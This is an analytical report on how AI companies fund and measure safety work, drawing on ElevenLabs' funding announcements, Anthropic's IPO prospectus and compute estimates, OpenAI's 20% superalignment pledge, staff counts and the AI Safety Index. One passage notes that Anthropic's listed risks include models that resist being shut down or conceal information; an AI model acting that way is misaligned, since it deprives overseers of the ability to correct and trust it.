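| Anthropic, April 2022 | $580M | Infrastructure to study increasingly powerful models | Yes, as research on those models |
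| Anthropic, March 2025 | $3.5B | New models; compute; interpretability and alignment research; international expansion | Yes, no amount |

ElevenLabs added safety to its list of uses for funding after a year and dropped it two years later, while Anthropic kept it but listed it among other purposes. Neither company specified an amount for safety in these lists. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern for the industry.

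Anthropic's cash holdings also make it hard to trace whether the money from a funding round went to its stated purpose. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported that the company held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, equal to 80% of all the money it had raised since its founding. Anthropic can pay for a year's safety research from that cash, whatever it told investors in any one round.

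A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States has to file a prospectus, called an S-1, with the securities regulator. Anthropic's became public in October 2026, and it discusses danger at far greater length than any press release. Its section on risks is about 80 pages long according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), and over 90 according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), compared with 48 pages for the description of the business. The risks include models that resist being shut down or conceal information.

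Shareholders can sue a company that hid a serious risk from them, so a prospectus tends to list everything that might go wrong. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus do not commit it to spending anything. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Outsiders could check the promise about evaluators without seeing a budget.

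The prospectus does include one sum, a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying how AI changes the economy and society, Hindustan Times reports. This research concerns a harm that AI may cause, but it has little to do with misuse or with models that escape control. The share figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut* imply that about $105 billion of the money raised went to the company and about $2 billion to its seven co-founders, who sold some of their own shares. The $200 million is about 0.2% of what the company received.

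### Which promises ElevenLabs kept

"Strengthening AI safety" is too vague to verify. ElevenLabs was more specific elsewhere in the January 2024 announcement, where it said it would work that year on extending the Speech Classifier to "cover more voice AI models" and would partner with other distribution platforms so that more people could use it.

When it launched the classifier in 2023, ElevenLabs had already spoken of detecting audio from other commercial and open-source systems. Later descriptions of the tool are narrower. At one point ElevenLabs' *AI Speech Classifier* page carried a warning that the tool did not reliably recognise audio from Eleven v3, one of the company's own newer models. The product documentation, ElevenLabs' *AI speech classifier*, describes it as a way to check whether ElevenLabs generated a file. More recently, ElevenLabs has called it a "legacy tool" that works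 only on the company's older speech models.

Its successor, the ElevenLabs Audio Detector, looks for a watermark, a hidden pattern that the company adds to the sound when it generates a clip. If the detector finds none, it falls back on the old classifier. ElevenLabs says on its help page that the detector cannot check audio from other platforms and will not pick up watermarks from Google, NVIDIA or OpenAI, even though they use the same watermarking system as ElevenLabs, SynthID.

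Nearly three years after ElevenLabs promised to "work on" wider coverage, its public tool still covers only ElevenLabs audio. For users, the company has not kept this promise, although it committed only to working on the problem and its engineers may have tried.

The plan to work with distribution platforms has had little more success. ElevenLabs states in *Will watermarks cause my content to be flagged, downranked, or demonetized* that no other platform can currently detect its watermarks. The company offered its older classifier to selected partners from the start and may have arranged for platforms to use it, but it has not named one that does.

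ElevenLabs did something related within the promised year. In July 2024 it gave Reality Defender, a US company that detects deepfakes (synthetic imitations of real people), access to its data and models, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Tied to Fake Biden Robocall Aims to Combat Misuse* (2024). Reality Defender gained over 295 hours of synthetic speech for training, and ElevenLabs' *Advancing AI Safety with Reality Defender* reports that Reality Defender's detectors now cover all of ElevenLabs' voice models. Rival voice companies have made similar deals. Biometric Update describes Respeecher's in *Deepfake detection firms buy, build and buddy up to combat growing threat* and Hume's in *Reality Defender partners with Hume AI for early access*. A detector trained on several companies' voices comes closer to the 2024 promise than anything ElevenLabs built itself.

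The Reality Defender deal does not count as full delivery, for two reasons. Reality Defender's customers are governments and large companies, as ElevenLabs noted in its announcement, whereas anyone could use the classifier for free. The deal also followed researchers' concerns that someone had used ElevenLabs technology to fake President Joe Biden's voice, and those concerns are a likely cause other than the January round. A separate collaboration with Loccus, a voice-security company, is harder to assess because ElevenLabs described its aims but did not say what the two companies would produce. Hiya, another voice-security firm, has since bought Loccus.

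By comparison, ElevenLabs kept the product promises in its January 2024 announcement. It said it would soon release a studio for dubbing whole films, a mobile app that reads text aloud and its marketplace for cloned voices. All three appeared as existing products in the announcement a year later, by which time the company had paid more than $2 million to the owners of voices. These promises were easier to keep because the products were nearly finished, but the company evidently does what it announces when the work is close to completion and brings in customers.

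The largest addition to ElevenLabs' detection tools came after a funding round in which it had not mentioned safety. Fletcher announced in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that the company would start watermarking its audio with technology from Google DeepMind. The watermark is inaudible and survives trimming, speed changes and conversion to another file type. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* (2026) dates the first watermarked clips to June 2026, four months after the Series D. Watermarking began with free users' speech and was due to extend to all the company's audio products in July. ElevenLabs says that audio from other companies' models sold through its platform generally carries no watermark.

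Fletcher mentions that a growing number of jurisdictions require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, so the law is at least as plausible a cause as the new funding. One broken promise and one unannounced safeguard are a small sample, but they suggest that the wording of a funding announcement is a poor predictor of what the company will build.

### Why safety may have dropped out

The simplest explanation for the silence in 2026 is that safety had become a lower priority, but the watermark and a remark by Staniszewski count against this. Biometric Update's *ElevenLabs raises $500M to globally scale enterprise voice AI agent adoption* reports that, shortly before the Series D announcement, he told a podcast that voice models were about to become a commodity and that the company's future lay in deepfake detection and conversational agents. If ElevenLabs expects to sell detection,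 that work could grow as product development. But the Series D announcement did not mention detection either, so detection was probably not a main purpose of the $500 million.

A change of audience explains the wording better. In 2024 ElevenLabs was writing in an election year, when fake political audio was in the news and the company had joined an industry agreement on protecting elections. By 2026 it was addressing large organisations, which were on their way to providing most of its revenue, and openly discussing a stock-market listing. The February announcement promoted the "reliability, integrations, testing, and monitoring" of its agents, all of which protect the business that deploys them. In May the company quoted an investor from Deutsche Telekom's venture arm on the need for quality, low latency and security. This shift is roughly what the economic models would predict.

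ElevenLabs may also have omitted safety because it had become routine. Consent checks and moderation were in place by early 2024, and a company doesn't need to announce every year that it will keep paying for them. But research is just as routine, and ElevenLabs mentioned it in every round. Routine can explain the omission only if the company also thought its readers cared less about safety than about research.

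The next round, which Stanciuc reports is planned for early 2027, should help distinguish between these explanations. If the audience determines the wording, another announcement aimed at business customers will probably omit safety again, while the prospectus for any later listing will discuss it at length as a risk, as Anthropic's does. If ElevenLabs instead stated how much it would spend on detection or moderation, outsiders would have a figure to compare with its accounts for the first time.

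## What accounts and compute figures show

A company's funding announcement describes how it intends to spend new money. Its accounts record what it spent, and its directors can face penalties for misstating them. Accounts would be the best evidence on safety spending if companies had to report it separately, but accounting rules in the United States, Britain and Hong Kong do not require this.

### Where safety spending sits in the accounts

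US and international accounting rules both require a company to disclose how much it charged to research and development (R&D) in each period, but not what the research was for. Software companies usually report their other costs under cost of revenue (the cost of delivering the product to paying customers), sales and marketing, and general administration. Safety spending is spread across these lines.

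| Safety work | Where it probably appears | What else is on that line |
|---|---|---|
| Research on detecting synthetic speech | Research and development | Training of new models, researchers' wages |
| Software that scans what users generate | Cost of revenue | Running the models for paying customers |
| Human moderators | Cost of revenue or general administration | Customer support, or finance and management |
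| Audits and regulatory lawyers | General administration | Rent, ordinary legal work, executives' pay |

Companies have some freedom in assigning costs, so the same moderator could appear on different lines at two companies.

Even less financial information is available for ElevenLabs. Its parent is a private US corporation, and US law generally does not make private companies publish accounts. If a British subsidiary files accounts, they cover only that subsidiary, which may do little more than employ staff and charge the parent for their work. The recurring revenue and headcounts in the company's announcements do not show its costs.

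MiniMax, a Chinese company that sells speech, text and video models, had to disclose much more when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the listing documents to study how the company spent its computing budget. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute from the last quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. The prospectus divides revenue by product, with the Hailuo video models bringing in 32.7% in 2025, but Denain and Wu worked with a single total for R&D compute. If MiniMax did any research on preventing voice fraud, that total includes the cost without showing it separately.

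Outsiders can sometimes estimate how such a total breaks down. Denain and Wu did this for final training runs, which produce the released models. They divided the number of arithmetic operations needed to train each model by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplied the result by the hourly price of renting a chip. For example, a model might need 10²⁴ operations on chips that could perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ a second but run at a quarter of that speed. Training would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and, at $2 an hour, cost about $2.2 million. They estimated that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai (another Chinese developer) and about 10% at OpenAI in 2024.

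Outsiders can estimate the cost of a released model from clues to its size, but they can't estimate the cost of a project to detect cloned voices in the same way because it gives no such clues.

### Who paid Anthropic's costs

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice in November. The cover of the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. That duty does not oblige it to publish a safety budget, but Delaware law requires it to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public purpose, and it could include a safety figure in that report.

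Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The loss is the best-known number in the filing, but it is a misleading measure of spending because about $94.3 billion of it is an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that investors can convert into shares, and those notes became more valuable as the company's valuation rose. Accounting rules treat the increase as a loss, although no cash left the company.

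The operating loss is a better guide because it excludes that charge. The table's figures up to June 2026 come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), and its third-quarter figures come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Operating costs are revenue plus the operating loss.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Operating costs | Part of costs that revenue did not cover |
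|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41M | $551M | $592M | 93% |
| 2024 | $386M | $2,980M | $3,366M | 89% |
| 2025 | $4,585M | $8,060M | $12,645M | 64% |
| January–June 2026 | $16,286M | $693M | $16,979M | 4% |
| July–September 2026 | $16,956M | $567M | $17,523M | 3% |

In 2023 investors paid for almost everything Anthropic did, including its safety research. Its early funding rounds paid for safety in the limited sense that the company would not have existed without them. By 2026 customers were covering nearly all the costs. The percentages are a rough guide to who paid, since some costs used no cash, such as a $2.0 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 for Anthropic's programme of matching donations.

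Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and used up only $9.4 billion of it, thezvi notes, counting short-term investments as well as cash as money it still held. Its revenue since the start of 2023 was $21.3 billion, so customers had paid for roughly two-thirds of its spending. Most of the money raised had not yet been spent on safety work or anything else.

The money Anthropic raised by selling shares will mostly go on compute. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, about half of it due by 2030. Before listing, Anthropic estimated that, at the midpoint of its price range, the public offering and a private sale of shares to business partners would raise $84.6 billion after fees. Observer reports that $70.7 billion of the commitments, more than four-fifths of that sum,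 falls due in the year to September 2027. If investors' money increases safety work at Anthropic, it will do so largely through the share of chips that managers assign to that work. The company calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides that compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

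### What the filing reveals about research and safety

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Anthropic's Claude models took at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

The research budget covers wages as well as compute. Tom's Hardware calculates that 66% of revenue, about $10.7 billion, was left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. The company still made an operating loss of $0.7 billion, so R&D and general administration together must have cost about $11.4 billion.

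R&D costs grew about fivefold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while revenue grew fourteenfold. If safety research had kept a constant share of R&D, its share of revenue would have fallen by nearly two-thirds without anyone deciding to cut it. The simple economic model predicts this for a fast-growing company, so a falling share of revenue is poor evidence that a lab has lost interest in safety.

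The filing describes some effects of caution on the business, though not as a budget. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The accounts have no line for such a delay. Anthropic buys most of its chips years ahead and pays for them regardless of how it uses them, so the effect of the delay is a later product.

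Anthropic also gave up some sales when it cut off customers who broke its policies in August. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, reports the company's estimate that these customers generated 5–7% of its revenue between January and September, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. That is far more than any sum the company has publicly set aside for safety. But according to Mint, these customers probably included other AI labs that were training their own models on Claude's answers. Cutting off a competitor that copies the product is good business as well as a safeguard. The filing as reported does not separate these labs from customers who broke the policies in other ways, such as by preparing cyberattacks, so the revenue given up for safety could be anywhere from very little to most of the total.

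Safety may soon cost Anthropic more. In the November amendment, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" one of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a self-written set of rules that requires stricter precautions for more capable models. The threshold concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, and Rijo explains that reaching it would trigger additional safety rules.

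The accounts are more precise about harm that Anthropic has already had to pay for. Its 2025 operating loss includes $1.5 billion for the Bartz settlement, which ended a lawsuit by authors over the use of pirated copies of their books. The accounts do not show how much the company spent that year to prevent other legal claims.

Securities rules can force a company to publish figures it has left out. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that the table of contractual obligations was blank in Anthropic's first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the public filing in October. The amendment of 2 November gave a total of $895.4 billion. The June accounts would also have become too old to use on 13 November, so Anthropic had to add third-quarter accounts if it wanted to list after that date. These rules help investors learn about debts and sales, but no rule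 requires a safety figure, so Anthropic did not need to include even a blank entry for one.

### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

Anthropic has given the most specific public figure for safety compute at a large lab. In an analysis of 17 September 2026, it estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of the same total. The two categories may overlap because AI systems can do safety research.

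The total is R&D compute, so it excludes compute used to answer customers' questions. EconoTimes does not report how Anthropic decided which work counted as safety, and that choice could change the safety share considerably. Suppose that, out of every 100 units of R&D compute, 3 go to pure safety research, 6 go to work that makes the model both safer and more useful, and 91 go to making it more capable. The safety share is then 3% if the mixed work counts as capability research, 9% if it counts as safety, and 6% if it is split evenly.

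In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose counting R&D compute as capability research if it has any significant benefit for capabilities, even when it also improves safety. Other R&D compute goes into a separate category. They also separate the compute that serves customers from the compute for safeguard classifiers, which check customers' use for signs of misuse, and they put idle chips in their own category. They classify a company's internal use of its own models, such as writing code or testing a new model, by its purpose.

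They illustrate the scheme with an invented company. Serving customers takes 19% of its compute, and another 2% serves customers whose conversations the company also uses for training. Safeguard classifiers take 4%, capability research 64% and other R&D 4%. The remaining 7% is idle. If all the other R&D is safety research, safety takes 4% of all compute and about 6% of R&D compute. If the safeguard classifiers also count as safety, its share of all compute rises to 8%. The company could truthfully publish any of these three numbers.

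Even with an agreed rule, safety's share of compute in one week is a poor guide to its share over a year, because large training runs come in bursts. If final runs take 10% of a lab's R&D compute over a year, as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI in 2024, and the lab does them all within ten weeks, they would use about half of its R&D compute during those weeks. If safety always gets 6% of whatever is left, its share of R&D compute would be about 3% in those ten weeks and 6% in the others. A reader who sees only one week cannot tell which kind of week it was, or whether the share is rising.

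Anthropic also measured itself and chose which week to publish. However, a company that wanted to impress people would probably have found a larger number than 6%, so deliberate exaggeration is less likely. The estimate is reasonable evidence that safety's share of research compute was small that week, but it cannot support comparisons with other years or labs.

### Why 6% cannot be multiplied by the compute bill

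Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, but that includes the cost of serving customers, to which the 6% does not apply. Tom's Hardware assigns $5.93 billion to training, research and internal use. Six per cent of that is $356 million, a third less than the $537 million that 6% of the full amount would give.

The second figure is better but still rough. It relies on one week in July being typical of the six months before it. The $5.93 billion probably also includes some internal use of Claude unrelated to AI research, such as drafting documents for the finance department. Prices had changed too. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which Rijo reports cost significantly more than comparable capacity bought years ahead.

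A project's share of compute may not equal its share of spending. Denain and Wu note that research experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because jobs fail or wait for one another. A project can therefore account for 6% of the chip-hours and 6% of the bill while performing less than 6% of the calculations. Neither of these dollar figures includes the wages of safety researchers or the cost of classifiers that check customers' requests.

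Accounts may also understate what Anthropic gives up for safety. The company has said that customers want more compute than it can supply. In the first half of 2026 it earned about $6.80 for every dollar of compute it used to serve paying customers. If it could have sold the $356 million of safety compute at that average rate, it would have earned another $2.4 billion. The true figure is probably lower, since the next customer may pay less than the average one, but managers who compare safety research with sales will be thinking of a figure closer to $2.4 billion than to $356 million. A funding round does little to change this comparison until the company has used the money to buy more chips.

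### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), it announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years.

The words "secured to date" fixed the total at its level in July 2023. Suppose a company could use 100 units of compute a year when it made such a promise, and its capacity then tripled every year. It could keep the promise in full by using a fifth of its original capacity, or 20 units a year, for safety. That would be 20% of all its compute in the first year, 6.7% in the second, 2.2% in the third and 0.7% in the fourth.

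"Secured" is also ambiguous. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the computing power a developer uses from what it owns, because some developers mostly rent from cloud companies. A company may also have signed contracts for chips it hasn't received yet. The choice of total can matter a lot. A fifth of Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases would be about $180 billion, while a fifth of the compute it paid for in the first half of 2026 would be $1.8 billion.

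The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Later that month, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the company had never fulfilled the commitment. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, although its compute was far below the promised 20%. They also said that OpenAI had never made clear how it would spread the compute over the four years.

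If OpenAI planned to deliver most of the promised compute in the final year, a low figure in the first year did not break the promise. But refusing the team's requests and then dissolving it is hard to reconcile with a plan to give it much more later. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people close to a disbanded team may be bitter, but Leike's public complaint supports their account.

In August 2024, after five US senators had asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". The original promise was for research on controlling very powerful systems, but under this wording compute for any kind of safety work could count, perhaps including the filters that stop ChatGPT users from getting dangerous answers. The amount promised also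 grew, because 20% of the company's current compute is much more than 20% of what it had in July 2023. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 at about $5 billion. A fifth of that would have been $1 billion, twice what they estimate it spent on the final training runs of the models it released.

In 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer told MIT Technology Review that 5 to 10% of compute had moved to safety work. That is the size of the increase, and safety's total share depends on how much it had before. It would now be 25 to 30% if safety started with 20%, or 7 to 12% if it started with 2%. The second case seems more likely to me, because a company with a quarter or more of its compute on safety would have good reason to advertise the total.

 

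### How much should go to safety

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into safety and ethical use. They argued that safety research lags behind capabilities research. Scientists from China and the West had asked leading developers for the same minimum after a meeting at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. Bengio and Yao took part in that meeting, so the two proposals are not independent.

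The proposed one-third share is a judgment about priorities, not a calculation. Gan's model of compute allocation has a constant safety share of 14.8%, less than half as much, but this is only a rough comparison because the two shares refer to different totals.

Such figures can be compared only as shares of the same total. The table is based on the assumptions that R&D takes two-thirds of a lab's compute, close to Tom's Hardware's estimate for Anthropic, and that all safety compute counts as R&D. A share of the budget is also counted as an equal share of compute.

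| Figure | Total it refers to | Share of R&D compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026 | R&D compute | 6% | 4% |
| Compute that OpenAI moved to safety in 2026 | All compute, if taken literally | 7.5–15% | 5–10% |
| Gan's constant share | All compute | 22% | 14.8% |
| Altman's wording of the 20% pledge | All compute | 30% | 20% |
| Minimum proposed by Bengio and colleagues | R&D budget | 33% | 22% |

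Altman's 20% is nearly as demanding as the proposed third when both are calculated from the same total. Anthropic's estimate is less than a fifth of the proposed minimum. OpenAI's figure cannot be ranked above or below Anthropic's because it describes a change and may cover only R&D compute.

On the figures for the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have needed another $1.6 billion of safety compute to raise safety's share of R&D compute from 6% to a third. Diverting that from paying customers would have taken about two-thirds of the compute that served them, while diverting it from the rest of R&D would have cut that work by 29%. A voluntary minimum would probably fail unless several labs adopted it together, because of the collective action problem between rivals.

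A minimum share also gives a lab a reason to relabel work. A company could reach a third by counting every project that makes its models more reliable as safety work. Dean and Larsen's strict rule would prevent this, but it would give a lab no credit for safety research that also improves the product.

Bengio and colleagues wrote about budgets, which include wages as well as compute, and safety research may need more people and fewer chips than training new models does. Suppose a lab spends $6 billion on research compute and $5 billion on research staff, and safety gets 6% of the compute and 15% of the staff budget. Safety then receives $360 million of compute and $750 million of wages, or about 10% of the whole budget. The 15% is invented, but the example shows that safety's share of a lab's budget could be well above its share of compute and still far below a third.

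## What counts of staff and publications show

Large labs keep their wage bills and compute budgets private, but many of their employees describe their jobs on LinkedIn, and researchers usually sign their papers. Outsiders can count safety staff and safety publications without a company's help, though they have to decide for themselves what counts as safety.

### Safety staff at the large labs

The labs would not tell the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson how many of their employees work on safety, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate it. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, about 3.4% of the four labs' combined staff of more than 11,000. Olson (2026) published the result on 18 March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts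 Don’t*.

According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of the column, Glass.ai counted broadly, including fellows on temporary contracts, people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", and even participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. It probably missed employees whose profiles don't mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none gave another number. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI did not reply.

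Even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the share would be only about 7%, close to Anthropic's estimate of 6% for research compute. A large undercount therefore wouldn't change the conclusion that a small minority of staff work on safety. A different definition of safety work might change it, and Anthropic's objection is essentially about that definition.

Counts of safety staff depend heavily on the definition used. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* looked at the organisations' websites and estimated that Anthropic had about 40 full-time technical safety researchers, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic, published about six months later, is three times as high. Anthropic was growing, but much of the difference is probably because Glass.ai also counted people who keep systems secure or protect users' mental health.

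The same analysis estimated that about 620 people worked on technical safety worldwide in 2025, roughly double its author's figure for 2022. The three labs employed 85 of them, or 14%. The UK government's AI Security Institute had 50, more than any single lab. On these numbers, investors in the labs were paying for only a small part of the world's technical safety research. Using Glass.ai's figure of 373 instead of 85 would raise the labs' share to about 41%. Readers objected that the analysis misses many academics who do safety research without calling it that. It also lists one organisation, Apart Research, twice.

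Job adverts give some idea of how headcounts will change. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified the open roles at the large labs in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related work had grown from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson did not count safety roles separately, and they caution that one advert may lead to ten hires or none. If a lab hires mainly salespeople, the share of its staff who work on safety will fall, even if the balance between safety and capability researchers stays the same.

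Headcount is also a poor guide to influence. Olson herself points out that one person was the main author of the 84-page "constitution" on how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. About a dozen of Google DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees did most of the work on protein folding that won its chief executive a Nobel Prize.

### What the labs publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) counts publications instead of people. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic's between 2021 and 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke gave the titles to a Google language model, which estimated how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety if the model rated it at least 50% likely to be about safety. An item could therefore count as non-safety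 even if safety was its most likely topic, as with a title rated 45% safety, 40% capabilities and 15% other.

Finke then fitted a line of joined straight segments to each company's yes-or-no results to estimate its safety share at every date. Anthropic's share fell in what Finke calls a "very robust downwards trend", while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke had expected Anthropic to come out well ahead, and concluded that its reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its output around 2023. Someone judging only by recent publications might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

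These trends are based on small numbers. Anthropic published about 17 posts a year, and if exactly half of its work were about safety, chance alone could put the measured share in a single year anywhere from 30% to 70%. The fitted line reduces this noise by pooling neighbouring years, but Finke notes that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. Finke also warns against comparing Google DeepMind's share with the others, because an index of papers includes far more routine work than a company blog.

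Some of Anthropic's decline may come from where it publishes. When Finke reposted the study on a discussion forum, a reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which the study had not searched. Finke agreed that a second version should include it. A later count could miss OpenAI posts in the same way, since OpenAI launched its own alignment blog in December 2025, according to its survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

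Finke calls the study an accurate measurement of something only doubtfully connected to the real question, which is about right. The study is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's main blog has shifted towards products and capabilities, but it gives little indication of how many of the company's researchers work on safety.

### The AI Safety Index

Finke considers the AI Safety Index a much better attempt at the same task. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index grades how responsibly companies develop and release AI, using 37 indicators in six domains:

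- risk assessment, such as tests for dangerous capabilities
- current harms, including results on safety benchmarks, watermarking and military use
- safety frameworks, which are companies' written rules for handling dangerous models
- existential safety, meaning preparation for systems that match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers
- information sharing

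Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. They used the American scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3 points, a C 2.0 and an F 0. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition, which covered eight companies.

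| Company | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
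| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | – | F | No |

Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's score is 0.02 points short of the C+ it had in December, so its fall may mean very little. xAI's fall is more substantial. A D requires 1.0, so xAI must have lost at least 0.35 points.

Richer companies do not reliably score higher. Anthropic and OpenAI have raised enormous sums and rank first and second, while Mistral, a much smaller French company, ranks last. But Google and Meta make very large profits, and both rank below Anthropic, which was still making an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. xAI has raised tens of billions of dollars and received a failing score. Alibaba, one of China's largest companies, scored almost the same as Z.ai, a far smaller one.

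Changes over time are more informative than the ranking because they compare each company with itself. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about three and a half times its revenue for the whole of 2025, yet its grade did not change. Of the eight companies in both editions, one improved, three kept the same grade and four fell. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) emphasised that the leading labs had weakened earlier commitments. The comparison is imperfect because the institute had added two indicators and an expert to the panel, but nothing in it suggests that more money brings better grades.

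One reason may be that many of the indicators cost very little to satisfy, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy or signing the EU's code of practice for AI. Others, like controlled trials of whether a model helps people cause harm, are expensive. But money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle even in risk assessment, the domain with the expensive tests, because some rich companies did poorly there. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, but Meta got a D+, xAI a D- and Alibaba Cloud an F.

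The index also rewards disclosure, which is not the same as safety. The five companies that answered the institute's survey have the five highest scores, and answering it is one of the indicators. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported that Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach. None of the 37 indicators measures a company's safety budget or headcount, so a large increase in safety spending might not improve a company's grade, and the grade could improve without one.

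### The same counts for voice companies

The institute chooses companies mainly by how their general models rank on a public leaderboard, so it does not grade companies that specialize in synthetic speech. Anyone who wants a comparable assessment of ElevenLabs has to put one together from the company's website and announcements.

The company's total headcount rose from 40 in January 2024 to 120 a year later and over 800 in September 2026. The number of its safety staff is not public. Its staff page and job adverts show that it has safety roles, but not how many.

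As a rough comparison, ElevenLabs would have needed one or two safety staff in January 2024, four a year later and about 27 in September 2026 to match the labs' average of 3.4%. A voice company may well need a larger share than a lab, because people have to listen to the audio that its software flags. Thirty full-time moderators would put ElevenLabs above the labs' average even if it had no safety researchers.

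The company has taken roughly one major public step against misuse a year (the Speech Classifier, the Reality Defender deal, and the watermark with its new detector), while its staff grew twentyfold. That pace does not show that the safety team stayed small, because extra staff may have gone into moderation, which leaves no public trace.

A publication count like Finke's would be a poor measure of this work. Google DeepMind developed the watermark and Reality Defender trained its own detectors, so any research papers would be theirs. Research from ElevenLabs' partnership with the UK AI Security Institute could also appear under the institute's name. ElevenLabs supplied speech data and built the watermark into its products, and engineering of this kind seldom leads to a paper. But a watermark is just as useful to someone whose voice a criminal has cloned if another company invented it.

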